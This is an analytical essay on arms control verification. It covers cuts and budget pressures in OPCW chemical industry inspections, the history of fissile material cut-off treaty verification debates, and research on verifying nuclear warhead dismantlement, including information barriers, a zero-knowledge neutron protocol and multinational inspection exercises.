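Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year. In 2020 it carried out only 55 of the 169 it had planned at "other" sites, and in 2021 only 38 of 162. The total did not return to its old level when travel resumed, and the OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for each of 2024 and 2025.

Although India receives many of these inspections, it objected to the cut and asked for more. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement on the draft budget for 2026 and 2027, the Indian delegation to the OPCW regretted that the plan for 2026 contained only 210 inspections. It argued that the organisation could afford 241 without a larger budget, and that members had already endorsed this number in 2023. In November 2025 the members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. In a later statement, *Biennial Programme and Budget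 of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027*, the delegation insisted that 241 was "a restoration to the previous level" and not an increase. It suggested using late contributions from 2024 if money ran short.

Britain also welcomed the return to 241 in its *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties* and repeated its support the following March in its *Statement to the 111th session of the executive council of the OPCW* (2026). The disagreement over which plants to inspect has therefore not produced a simple split between Western and developing countries over how many to inspect.

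Spending on verification was due to rise by about €960,000 between 2026 and 2027, and the number of inspections by 31. Even if the extra inspections accounted for the whole increase, they would cost only about €31,000 each, and together just over 1 per cent of the OPCW's annual budget.

The organisation then faced a much larger shortfall. On 23 November 2026, Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told members that it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution for the year (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). A report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), put the unpaid contributions at about €20 million. Dallafior ordered all branches to pause operational activities from 1 December while the organisation reviewed its plans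 for 2027.

The 241 inspections planned for 2027 are now in doubt, particularly since members had approved that year's budget only provisionally. The United States cannot legally reduce the number of inspections by itself, but as the largest contributor it can have much the same effect by paying late. A small contributor that withheld its dues would barely affect the programme. A pause reduces inspections in every country, including the United States.

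### Bias per country and per plant

The regional figures for 2021 show which countries the selection rules favour. The last column is each region's share of planned inspections divided by its share of sites, so a value above 1 means more planned inspections per site than the world average.

| Region | Share of "other" sites | Share of planned inspections | Inspections relative to sites |
|---|---|---|---|
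| Asia | 59% | 47% | 0.8 |
| Western Europe and other states, including the United States | 31% | 35% | 1.1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5% | 7% | 1.4 |
| Eastern Europe, including Russia | 4% | 9% | 2.3 |
| Africa | 1% | 2% | 2.0 |

Asia received the most inspections but the fewest for the size of its industry. An Asian government could reasonably feel singled out based on the number of inspections, while a plant manager in Poland or South Africa could complain that their region is inspected more heavily for its size. The African figure is the least reliable because it rests on only about three inspections, or 2 per cent of those planned.

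The size of a country's industry explains most of this. In 2019 Britain received seven inspections at the 84 "other" sites it had declared, or about 8 per cent, twice the world average. India received 19 that year, which under the annual cap means it had at least 320 sites and a rate of at most 6 per cent. One unnamed country, almost certainly China, still had close to 1,000 uninspected sites in 2021, and the cap kept its rate at about 2 per cent or less. A British plant was therefore at least four times as likely to be inspected as a Chinese one.

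These figures show a bias against plants in countries with small chemical industries, but not against developing countries or in favour of the nuclear-weapon states as a group. Britain, a nuclear-weapon state, has one of the higher rates. The same formula and cap apply to every country, so another country with Britain's plants would face about the same number of inspections. China benefits from the cap because it has so many factories, as would any other country with more than 340 sites.

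The imbalance may become more noticeable as inspectors run out of new sites to visit. By 2021, three-quarters of the countries with inspectable industry had few or no uninspected "other" sites left. The OPCW expected that only four or five countries would soon have large numbers of uninspected plants. Unless members raise the limit of 20, the OPCW will have to use more of its inspections to revisit sites in smaller countries while hundreds of plants in the largest countries remain uninspected.

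## Verification in the fissile material treaty talks, 1993 to today

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies one set of inspection rules to every member. Since 1993 governments have discussed a similar approach for plants that produce fissile material, chiefly highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty would ban the production of this material for nuclear weapons. Non-nuclear-weapon states have already accepted such a ban and inspections to verify it, so the treaty would mainly affect the five nuclear-weapon states and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

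A verified ban would for the first time oblige all five weapon states to let international inspectors into plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. They now choose which plants to offer the IAEA, although European law obliges France to admit Euratom's inspectors to its civil plants. The treaty would also cover military production plants, which the voluntary offers exclude.

### The 1993 resolution and the Shannon mandate

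According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty (FMCT) Fact Sheet* (2023), Eisenhower formally proposed a cutoff in the production of fissile material for weapons in 1956, and the Soviet Union opposed it until Gorbachev endorsed it in January 1989. President George H. W. Bush then rejected it. When President Clinton revived the proposal in September 1993, the United States had made no fissile material for weapons since 1988 and had more than it needed, so a ban would have barely constrained it.

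That December the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 48/75L by consensus, calling for a "non-discriminatory, multilateral and internationally and effectively verifiable treaty". Earlier resolutions had covered "production and stockpiling", but this one dropped stockpiles to win consensus (du Preez 2005, *The Fissban*).

The task went to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva where any member can block a decision. Its members asked the Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, to find terms they could all accept. *The Shannon Mandate* (Shannon, 1995) reported that they had agreed on a committee to negotiate a treaty, using the 1993 resolution's wording as its mandate. Some delegations thought this wording covered only future production, while others thought it also covered past production or the management of existing material. The report left the question open by allowing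 any delegation to raise these issues in the committee.

The mandate helped the weapon states within two months, when the NPT's parties extended that treaty indefinitely, partly in return for a promise of prompt talks on fissile material. The non-nuclear-weapon states thus gave up the leverage of an expiry date before the talks had produced anything. In 1998 the conference set up a negotiating committee that met for only a few weeks.

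### Focused and comprehensive verification

A UN group of experts from 25 governments compared the main verification options in 2014 and 2015. Its report, the UN General Assembly's *Group of Governmental Experts to make recommendations on possible aspects* (2015), describes two approaches. Under a focused system, inspectors would visit enrichment plants and reprocessing plants (which separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel), then follow the new material to wherever the state stored or processed it. A comprehensive system would resemble safeguards in non-nuclear-weapon states, adding power reactors, spent fuel stores and most of the plants that prepare uranium.

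The most detailed public cost estimate is still Fishbone and Sanborn's *Routine Inspection Effort Required for Verification of a Nuclear Material Production Cutoff* (1994). It listed about 650 facilities in the five weapon states, India, Pakistan and Israel, and multiplied the number of facilities of each type by the inspection effort that type would typically need. The focused system appears twice in the table because the paper also estimated the cost of a lighter version.

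| System | Routine inspections | Person-days a year | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Almost all types of nuclear plant, including power reactors | 29,000 | $230 million |
| Focused, at normal IAEA intensity | Enrichment and reprocessing plants, and sites handling new weapon-usable material | 23,000 | $184 million |
| Focused, with lighter inspection | Checks on production and the use of new material, with wider declarations | 8,300 | $66 million |

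In 1993 the IAEA's safeguards department spent about 8,150 person-days on inspections worldwide, on a budget of about $65 million. Even the lightest verification system for the treaty would have doubled the department's work.

Narrowing the system saves less than one might expect, because every option still covers the plants that make plutonium, which are the most expensive to inspect. Fishbone and Sanborn allowed 935 person-days of inspection a year for a large reprocessing plant, against nine for an ordinary power reactor. They assumed that 16 such reprocessing plants were running, which accounted for more than half the effort in every option. A closed plant would need only 30 person-days a year. If half the 16 had closed, the comprehensive system would cost about $174 million and the focused one about $126 million at the same rates. Several have closed since, including both of Britain's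 large plants at Sellafield, so the original totals are probably too high before adjusting for inflation.

The IAEA made its own estimate of verification costs in 1995, based on 995 facilities in eight states. Tariq Rauf, the agency's head of verification policy, presented it in Geneva in August 2006. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the One Thousand and Thirty-Seventh Plenary Meeting* (2006) puts the cost at €50 million to €150 million a year, depending on what inspectors would have to check. The upper figure was more than the agency's whole safeguards budget at the time of the meeting, which was $146 million including voluntary contributions.

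A focused system would miss some kinds of cheating that a comprehensive one might catch. Suppose a weapon state built a small secret reprocessing plant and supplied it with spent fuel from a power station. Inspectors under a comprehensive system would count that fuel and might notice the loss, but under a focused system nobody would count it. Rauf told the conference that checking anything less than the whole fuel cycle could not give the assurance that the IAEA provides in non-nuclear-weapon states. He added that a system limited to production would not show whether a state had enlarged its weapons stock in other ways, such as importing material or using old civil plutonium.

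A comprehensive system would have gaps too. A secret plant could use fuel or uranium that the state had set aside before the treaty and never declared. Finding such a plant would require the right to search undeclared places, and neither estimate for routine inspection in the table includes the cost of those searches. Modern centrifuge plants are especially hard to find because they are small, use little electricity and release particles that do not travel far.

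Large declared plants are hard to verify under either system. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten times the IAEA's significant quantity. *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (Podvig, Shea and Fedchenko, 2017) describes a 2005 leak at Britain's THORP plant, containing about 160 kilograms of plutonium, that went unnoticed for about eight months. The leak was an accident at a civil plant under Euratom safeguards, and an operator trying to hide a loss could avoid detection for at least as long.

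### One standard or several

The IAEA's quantities reflect what a state would need for its first bomb. For a state with thousands of bombs, one more matters much less. Podvig and colleagues consider a standard, familiar from American and Soviet arms control, under which inspectors need only detect violations large enough to threaten other parties, in time for those parties to respond. The idea goes back at least to a 1964 American working paper, quoted by du Preez, under which inspectors would have had to rule out only a "significant increase" in a nuclear power's existing stockpile.

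The table uses Podvig and colleagues' figures for unsafeguarded stocks, in tonnes. Its last column shows how much eight kilograms, the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, would increase each state's plutonium stock.

| State | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium | Increase from 8 kg of plutonium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 680 | 180 | 0.004% |
| United States | 599 | 85.6 | 0.01% |
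| France | 26 | 7 | 0.1% |
| United Kingdom | 19.8 | 3.2 | 0.3% |
| China | 18 | 1.8 | 0.4% |
| India | 3.2 | 5.7 | 0.1% |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Pakistan | 3.1 | 0.2 | 4% |

A verification standard that loosened as a state's stock grew would make inspections lightest in Russia and the United States and much stricter in Pakistan. This is defensible on security grounds, but it would reward the states that made the most material before the ban. It would also require the nuclear-armed states to declare their stocks in enough detail for others to check, which few are willing to do.

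Podvig and colleagues suggest that the treaty could avoid the charge of discrimination by setting a single standard that nuclear-armed states can meet. Non-nuclear-weapon states would meet it automatically through their stricter safeguards. The standard would tighten as stocks fell. The rules would be formally equal, but a Japanese plant would still face tougher checks than an American one until the United States had given up most of its material.

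### The American reversals of 2004 and 2009

The Clinton administration supported international verification. The Bush administration reviewed the policy in 2003 and announced in July 2004 that effective verification was not realistically possible. According to du Preez, it argued that inspections thorough enough to work could compromise the "core national security interests" of important signatories and would cost so much that many countries would hesitate to accept them. That autumn the General Assembly again endorsed the Shannon mandate. Only the United States and Palau voted against it, while Britain and Israel abstained.

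In May 2006 the United States presented its alternative in Geneva. Its *Draft Treaty on the Cessation of Production of Fissile Material* (2006) would have banned new production for weapons for 15 years, with any extension requiring consensus. It would have entered into force once the five nuclear-weapon states had ratified it. It did not cover existing stocks or provide for international inspectors. Each party could use information from its "national means and methods", consult a state it suspected, call a meeting of the parties or go to the Security Council, where a complaint against any of the five would probably have met a veto.

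The accompanying US *White Paper on a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* (2006) went further than the 2004 statement. It argued that even extensive and costly inspections would not give high confidence in compliance, and that weak ones could be worse than none because governments might stop watching for violations themselves. It also argued that leaving verification out would make the treaty quicker to negotiate.

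UN Geneva's *Conference Continues Discussion on Stockpiles of Fissile Material* (2006) records that some delegations hoped the US draft would end the stalemate, while others disagreed with its scope. *India and the Draft US FMCT Text*, published by the Indian research institute IDSA, criticises the draft's lack of multilateral verification. In Pakistan, ISSI (2014) blames the long deadlock mainly on Washington's rejection of every compromise over the conference's programme of work.

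Technical specialists disputed the American conclusion. Du Preez cited a longstanding view among experts in the United States and elsewhere that monitoring could detect and deter secret production. He suspected that the administration's real concern was the secrecy of American weapons work and perhaps Israel's. Rauf's statement to the conference three months after the American draft supported the same view more cautiously. The IAEA thought verification possible with a system "quite similar" to its existing safeguards, and it was already inspecting enrichment plants in China and Britain.

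The American argument was strongest on secret enrichment plants, which the IAEA itself acknowledged were difficult to detect. But they are just as difficult to detect in non-nuclear-weapon states, and Washington did not conclude that safeguards there gave a false sense of security. The United States had pressed for stronger inspections after inspectors missed much of Iraq's programme. The 2006 draft would also have left detection to national intelligence, which has the same trouble finding a small plant, and most parties have little intelligence capability.

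President Obama reversed the policy in April 2009, when he said in Prague that the United States would seek a treaty that "verifiably" ended production of fissile material for weapons. He did not answer the 2004 findings point by point. No new detection method had made verification much easier since then, so the government had probably become willing to accept more uncertainty.

On 29 May 2009, the conference agreed on a mandate to begin negotiations, according to UNIDIR's *A Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty*. Pakistan joined the consensus but then objected to the practical arrangements, and in January 2010 it openly opposed starting talks.

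### The dispute over existing stocks

Pakistan's main objection is that a ban on new production alone would freeze India's advantage. India has almost 30 times as much unsafeguarded plutonium as Pakistan, although it separated most of this from power reactor fuel and says it is for civil breeder reactors. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their ban on trade with states outside comprehensive safeguards. Pakistan argues that India can now use imported uranium in power stations and save its own for weapons. It therefore wants any treaty to cover past production as well.

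India favours an internationally verified ban on future production only. The five nuclear-weapon states also want to exclude past production. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have declared that they no longer make fissile material for weapons. China has made no such public declaration, and for years it wanted talks on weapons in outer space to proceed alongside those on fissile material. Russia has insisted on keeping the negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament. France proposed a draft treaty in 2015, and the text published by IPFM supports effective international verification and refers to the Shannon report.

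Non-nuclear-weapon states are divided over whether the treaty should cover existing stocks. In the 1990s, Egypt, Iran and Algeria joined Pakistan in insisting that it should. In 2010, Brazil proposed a framework treaty with separate protocols for future production and existing material. Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have concentrated more on getting talks started.

Opponents of including existing stocks have a practical case, because past production is hard to verify. South Africa made only about 800 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for its weapons programme, yet the IAEA had to use electricity records and reports of chemical losses to explain a discrepancy in the accounts. Canada's declarations under its Additional Protocol reportedly ran to about 300,000 pages. Russia and the United States produced hundreds of tonnes over decades, some of it at plants with poor records.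 Several governments fear that an honest mistake in a historical declaration could lead to an accusation of cheating.

Leaving stocks out, however, makes the production ban harder to verify. If inspectors have no record of what a state had at the start, the state can claim that new plutonium predates the treaty. Chemical analysis can estimate when plutonium was last purified, because americium builds up in it over time. But weapon states sometimes remove the americium from old plutonium to keep it usable, which makes it look new. The 2006 American draft expressly excluded such work from its definition of production.

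Du Preez favours a compromise in which weapon states would place any material they declared surplus to their weapons programmes under permanent inspection, starting with an initial inventory and adding to it later. The ban would gradually cover more old material without requiring a full history of it. However, a government could avoid the obligation by declaring nothing surplus, as some of the UN experts objected in 2015. The material may also stay in secret weapon shapes for years, and inspectors could check it only with equipment that hides the measurements.

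### Naval fuel and former military plants

The treaty would not ban making highly enriched uranium for submarine reactors, so a state could produce material for its navy and later put it in bombs. Safeguards agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states contain a similar gap in paragraph 14. In 2005, du Preez counted about 170 nuclear-powered vessels, including 135 submarines owned by the United States and Russia.

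The UN experts discussed a "black box" approach, in which inspectors would measure what enters and leaves a naval fuel plant without seeing the fuel's design. That could show whether material had disappeared inside the plant, but it would be harder to apply once the uranium was in a submarine at sea. Enrichment for naval use would still be inspected, since nobody expects the treaty to exempt production. For the United States, the gap in naval fuel inspection is mostly theoretical for now, because it has set aside enough old uranium to fuel its ships for decades. A treaty that covered only future production would leave that reserve uninspected.

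Former military plants were not designed for inspection, so their pipes and tanks may be hard to measure. Decades of production have also left particles around the sites, which could trigger false alarms or hide traces of new production. Podvig and colleagues note that the IAEA nevertheless reached a clean conclusion in South Africa and Canada, both of which had once made material for weapons. They produced far less than the United States or Russia, so the precedent is encouraging but limited.

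Weapon states would probably also seek security exemptions for some old sites, as the United States did in its Additional Protocol. The UN experts broadly agreed that sensitive information needed protection, but many thought that a state refusing access should have to resolve the question in some other way, which the American exemption does not require.

### What the expert groups agreed, and the talks in 2026

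The 2014–15 group, which included experts from all five nuclear-weapon states and India but none from Pakistan or Israel, adopted its report unanimously. The members agreed that the treaty must ban production for weapons, that its obligations must apply equally to all parties, and that states with uninspected plants would face a large increase in verification. Most supported some form of non-routine inspection to look for secret production. They did not agree on stocks, on the definition of fissile material, or on whether verification should be focused or comprehensive.

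They also disagreed about what equality required. Some thought the treaty should correct the NPT's unequal safeguards. Others denied that the NPT was unequal, or argued that a treaty designed to correct another would itself discriminate. Under this last argument, any attempt to make the weapon states catch up would be unfair to them, so the existing difference would remain indefinitely.

A second group, also with 25 members, met in 2017 and 2018 under another Canadian chair, Heidi Hulan. Pakistan again stayed out. The group listed possible treaty provisions, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, for negotiators to draw on when drafting. It agreed that talks should begin without delay under the Shannon mandate, and asked for more work on how the verification models would operate and what they would cost. It did not choose between the models or settle the question of stocks.

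Negotiations have still not begun. In 2024 Canada, Germany and the Netherlands declined to put forward their usual General Assembly resolution on the treaty. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), they issued a statement expressing frustration with the lack of progress and openness to negotiating outside the Conference on Disarmament. Japan has organised the Friends of FMCT group, which held a high-level meeting in New York in 2025. By March 2026 the Conference on Disarmament had not agreed on a programme of work for the year.

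Negotiating elsewhere would remove Pakistan's power to block the talks, but Pakistan could still refuse to join the treaty, and Russia and China might stay out too. Inspectors would then mainly check American, British and French plants, many of them already closed, while the states most likely to be producing more weapons material stayed outside the treaty.

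## Joint research on verifying warhead dismantlement, 1996 to today

No treaty has required a state to take nuclear warheads apart in front of foreign inspectors. The United States dismantled 12,088 warheads between fiscal years 1994 and 2023, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026), but other governments have only its own statements as evidence. The other four nuclear-weapon states have released no information about dismantling theirs.

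New START inspectors could treat an object's place on a missile as good evidence that it was a warhead, but a container's place in a warehouse doesn't provide that evidence. To verify dismantlement, inspectors would have to confirm that the container holds a real warhead, track the warhead until workers have taken it apart, and check where its plutonium and uranium went. They would have to do this without learning how the warhead works.

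A host can usually reveal a secret to settle a dispute, but not a warhead design, because Article I of the NPT forbids weapon states to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make a bomb. Shea argues in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the same duty logically covers the IAEA, whose office for the project of that name he ran from 1996 to 2002. Article I restricts what Norwegian or Brazilian inspectors may learn more than it restricts what American inspectors may learn in Russia, so governments could use it as a reason to leave verification to the weapon states.

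### The Trilateral Initiative

Russia proposed the Trilateral Initiative, which it began with the United States and the IAEA in September 1996. The project aimed to put plutonium and highly enriched uranium that the two countries no longer wanted for weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring. Some of this material was still in the secret shapes of warhead parts, which ordinary safeguards could not handle. Ordinary safeguards also let the owner withdraw material, as they still do for the American surplus plutonium at K-Area.

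A joint working group first had to decide how much inspectors should prove. It chose a middle option between accepting only material without secret properties, which needed no new system, and following warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The group would accept secret objects without trying to establish that they came from warheads. The system could therefore have shown that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, but not that a state had taken a warhead apart.

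According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), inspectors would have asked whether each container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold set for that facility. Specialists call such agreed properties attributes. Gamma-ray measurements can establish the first two, because each isotope of plutonium emits gamma rays at its own energies. The group counted plutonium as weapons-grade if it had at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240. The system estimated the mass by combining the gamma-ray readings with a count of neutrons that arrive together, which come from atoms splitting inside the object.

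The raw readings could reveal design details, so the group put an information barrier between the detectors and the inspectors. Its prototype, AVNG, was a large box with detectors inside. For each question, it showed a green light for yes or a red one for no, and shut down if anyone opened it during a secret measurement.

Attributes are easy to agree on, but checks based on them are also fairly easy to cheat. If the threshold is 2 kilograms and a container should hold 4, the host could remove 1.9 kilograms and still pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host who knows the thresholds knows exactly which diversions will go undetected.

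The working group also used a looser standard than the IAEA applies elsewhere. It decided how many containers to check by assuming that the loss of about 1 per cent of the monitored stock could matter strategically, though it never formally adopted this figure. One per cent of the 34 tonnes of plutonium that each country agreed in 2000 to dispose of is 340 kilograms, whereas the IAEA tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms in a non-nuclear-weapon state.

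In other respects the model agreement was stricter than a voluntary offer. A government could choose what to submit but could not later take it back for weapons. Monitoring would end only in a few cases, such as when the material became too dilute to use. At the plants that turned secret parts into ordinary plutonium, the IAEA would monitor everything that crossed the perimeter and enter once a year, under managed access, to check for hidden stocks.

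By November 2001 the United States and Russia had nearly agreed on the text. But the new Bush administration did not support the disarmament programme that the NPT's parties had adopted in 2000, which included the initiative, and Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. The separate plutonium agreement of 2000 had also drawn attention away from the initiative. In September 2002 the two governments declared the work complete, though Shea later wrote that they had "decided to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away".

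The working group's final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from starting. This was too optimistic, since the group had developed its method only for plutonium. The parties also had not agreed on what would make a transfer irreversible or on an official cost estimate. One unofficial estimate was $10 million a year. American and Russian laboratories kept working on AVNG, and a demonstration satisfied Russian security officials. The laboratories ran tests as late as 2010, but the IAEA would still have to determine for itself whether the equipment was reliable.

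### Why host and inspector distrust the equipment

The host checks that a measuring device can't store or transmit the secrets it detects, which specialists call certification. The inspector checks the device for a hidden switch that could make it show a green light regardless of what is in the box, which is called authentication. Each check can undermine the other, because whoever last had the device alone could have altered it.

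According to Mayhew, if the IAEA had supplied the equipment, American or Russian experts would have examined it using undisclosed methods. If they rejected it, they might not have explained why or even returned it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have had to make sure they had not tampered with it. The three parties therefore agreed to design, build and test the equipment together, but the project ended before they could do so.

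Simpler electronics may help both sides trust inspection equipment. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser 2018) describes a radiation detector that uses a 1970s processor, the 6502, and stores sensitive data only on punched cards. The chip's designers could hardly have planted a hidden switch for warhead inspections that nobody then imagined, so it is easier to trust than a modern chip, although both sides would still have to check the rest of the device.

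### The zero-knowledge protocol

The main alternative to attributes is a template, a detailed measurement of a reference warhead that inspectors compare with measurements of other objects. A template can distinguish one type of warhead from another and reveal missing material that a minimum-threshold test would miss. But it contains details of a secret design, which an ordinary information barrier has to store and protect.

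Glaser, Barak and Goldston looked for a way to compare two warheads without recording the fingerprint. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. They outlined it in 2012 and published the best-known version in 2014. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) sets out the steps.

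A beam of neutrons passes through the inspected object and reaches a bank of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form an image of the inside. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to enough neutrons to make up for those the reference warhead would block. If the object matches the reference warhead, every detector ends at the same total, the count it would have recorded with nothing in the beam.

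The table uses invented numbers for three detectors and an agreed total of 1,200. The substitute object has lighter material in one place and denser material in another.

| Detector | Preload | Count through a real warhead | Total | Count through a substitute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 500 | 1,200 | 620 | 1,320 |
| B | 900 | 300 | 1,200 | 300 | 1,200 |
| C | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 740 | 1,140 |

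The inspector sees only the totals. For a real warhead she gets 1,200 three times, which she could have predicted without an inspection, so she learns nothing about the design.

Counts vary because neutrons arrive at random. A count that averages 1,200 typically varies by its square root, about 35. Detector A's 1,320 is 120 above the expected count, or about 3.5 times the typical variation, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests. Detector C's 1,140 is only 60 below and could easily be noise. A substitute that changed the count by only 30, or 2.5 percent, would go undetected with this many neutrons, but with 100 times as many, a 2.5 percent change would be almost nine times the typical variation.

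The noise must not reveal the image either. If the host set each preload to an exact number, only the final exposure would vary, by about 22 at detector A and 17 at detector B, and after many inspections someone could work out the secret image from the difference. The host therefore makes the preloads with neutrons too, so that they also vary randomly. Two independent random counts averaging 700 and 500 add up to a total that varies just like a single count averaging 1,200, and so do counts averaging 900 and 300. Every detector then has the same noise as well as the same average.

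A dishonest host could prepare preloads to match the substitute, such as 580 for detector A. To prevent this, the host must present two sets of preloaded detectors, one for the reference warhead and one for the object under inspection, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set goes with which. If she puts the false set behind the real warhead and the honest set behind the substitute, detector A reads 1,080 in the false set and 1,320 in the honest one. The host has an even chance of escaping detection in one round. After ten rounds with fresh detectors, the chance is below one in a thousand.

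Philippe and colleagues also calculate the odds for larger groups. If a host presents nine fakes and one real reference warhead, with preloads to match, random assignment pairs the reference with its own preload one time in ten. If a mismatch also has a 10 per cent chance of passing the test, the host escapes detection 19 per cent of the time. A second independent round would cut this to less than 4 per cent.

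### The test with metal cubes

Philippe and colleagues tried the method at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Their detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny liquid droplets, some of which turned into visible bubbles when neutrons struck. The bubbles stayed in place, so the researchers could preload a tube with bubbles and add more later. The tubes had no electronics for either side to tamper with, and an inspector could take spares home to check.

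The "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a hood. The researchers placed seven detectors behind it and added up ten exposures for each arrangement, with an expected total of 1,191 bubbles. The matching pattern produced only ordinary noise. A left-to-right reversal, an extra steel cube and a missing steel cube all produced deviations too large to be plausibly explained by chance. Replacing one steel cube with aluminium was harder to detect. A matching object would produce a deviation that large about once in 77 tests, so Philippe and colleagues recommended a stricter criterion or more measurements.

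The test showed that the method works on simple objects, but it used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. In computer simulations for the 2012 version, which modelled 5,400 detector positions, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified warhead core. The test used only seven tubes and some cubes, so nobody can infer from it how well a full system would detect a small change in a real weapon.

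### What the protocol leaves unsolved

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, held a tabletop exercise on the protocol in September 2014. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) concluded that the protocol can show only that objects are alike. If the reference object is a fake, all the objects could match it and still be empty containers.

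One way to get a genuine reference warhead is to let inspectors choose it from missiles in service, much as they chose missiles to inspect under New START. A state is unlikely to keep fakes on missiles it relies on. Inspectors would then have to guard the warhead with seals and surveillance for as long as the agreement lasted, which could be years, because the protocol uses it in every later comparison. A broken seal might mean starting again with another warhead.

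Honest mistakes can also expose a host's secrets. In a separate paper, *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues explain that a failed test reveals part of the preloaded image. If the beam never switched on, the inspector would see the whole image. If the object were slightly out of line, its edges would appear in the counts, and even errors too small to notice could add up to useful information over many inspections. Philippe and colleagues regard the leak as a deterrent because a host that cheats risks revealing its own secrets, but an honest host with a faulty beam would reveal them too.

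Repetition takes longer with neutron beams than on computers. The Sandia researchers expected each measurement to take from tens of minutes to hours, and considered more than a few tens per object unrealistic. They still valued letting the inspector choose detectors at the last minute, which could also improve other measurement methods.

They also noticed a problem for countries that do not take part in an inspection. A zero-knowledge proof in cryptography convinces only the person who took part, since two partners could have faked the record. If American and Russian inspectors used the protocol on each other, Brazil would have to trust that they were not colluding. But a Brazilian inspector could choose the detectors herself and would learn no design secrets from a successful test. This is probably the protocol's greatest advantage for states without nuclear weapons.

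More recent work applies cryptography to warhead lists. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype in which a state publishes a digital commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, and later proves facts about the contents without opening it. The prototype could show that a state's declarations are consistent over time, but someone would still have to check that the listed warheads exist. Researchers have proposed similar cryptographic proofs about AI training.

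### Exercises with mock warheads

Britain offered in 2005 to work with other countries on disarmament verification, and began research with Norway in 2007, according to the UK government (2012). Hoibraten (2011) calls this the first collaboration between a weapon state and a non-weapon state on verifying warhead dismantlement. The partners started with the task they considered easiest, following a single warhead through dismantlement.

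Britain and Norway reversed their real roles, with Norway playing the weapon state and Britain the inspector, so that no Norwegian had to handle British secrets. The two fictional countries had a one-sided agreement, in which the weapon state invited the other to watch it dismantle one class of warhead. After a familiarisation visit, the main exercise took place in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway. It included the first field test of two information-barrier prototypes the partners had designed together, as the UK government (2010) reported to the NPT's parties.

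The exercise let both countries practise managed access and tracking sealed containers. It could not test whether inspectors would recognise a fake warhead, because everyone knew the object was fake. After 2010 the partners also studied how much confidence inspectors gain from such a process, as the NPT Review Conference's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes.

Britain and the United States could work closer to real weapons because both already had them. A joint report published by the US Department of Energy (2017) lists exercises at Burghfield and Pantex, where the two countries assemble and dismantle warheads. In 2010 and 2011 they played two fictional nuclear powers, Avalonia and Tachonia. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the teams negotiated the measuring equipment, the seals and the rules before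 Tachonian monitors followed the dismantlement of an Avalonian warhead. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, confidence between hosts and monitors was easy to disrupt. The hosts and monitors came from close allies with no real dispute, and Russian and American teams would probably find it harder to recover from a misunderstanding.

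Norway, Sweden, Britain and the United States then formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. In October 2017, after two years of preparation, they ran an exercise called LETTERPRESS at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons store in England. A multinational team inspected the site, whereas in earlier exercises one country had inspected another. In *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019) judged that the multinational arrangement had worked and that both the nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states had contributed.

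The largest group is the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV), which the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched in December 2014. It divided warhead dismantlement into 14 steps. In IPNDV's *Walkthrough Exercise Summary*, participants concluded that multinational monitoring should be possible, although tough challenges remained.

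Germany and France led the partnership's NuDiVe exercises, which took place in Germany and simulated dismantling a warhead. According to NTI, the exercises tested whether inspectors could verify that nobody had diverted nuclear material. Inspectors can do this by controlling what enters and leaves the dismantlement area, without watching the work inside. This method protects the warhead's design well, but inspectors must know what was in the container at the start. A Belgian-led project in the same period assessed ways to detect nuclear material or confirm its absence.

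### Can non-weapon states inspect warheads?

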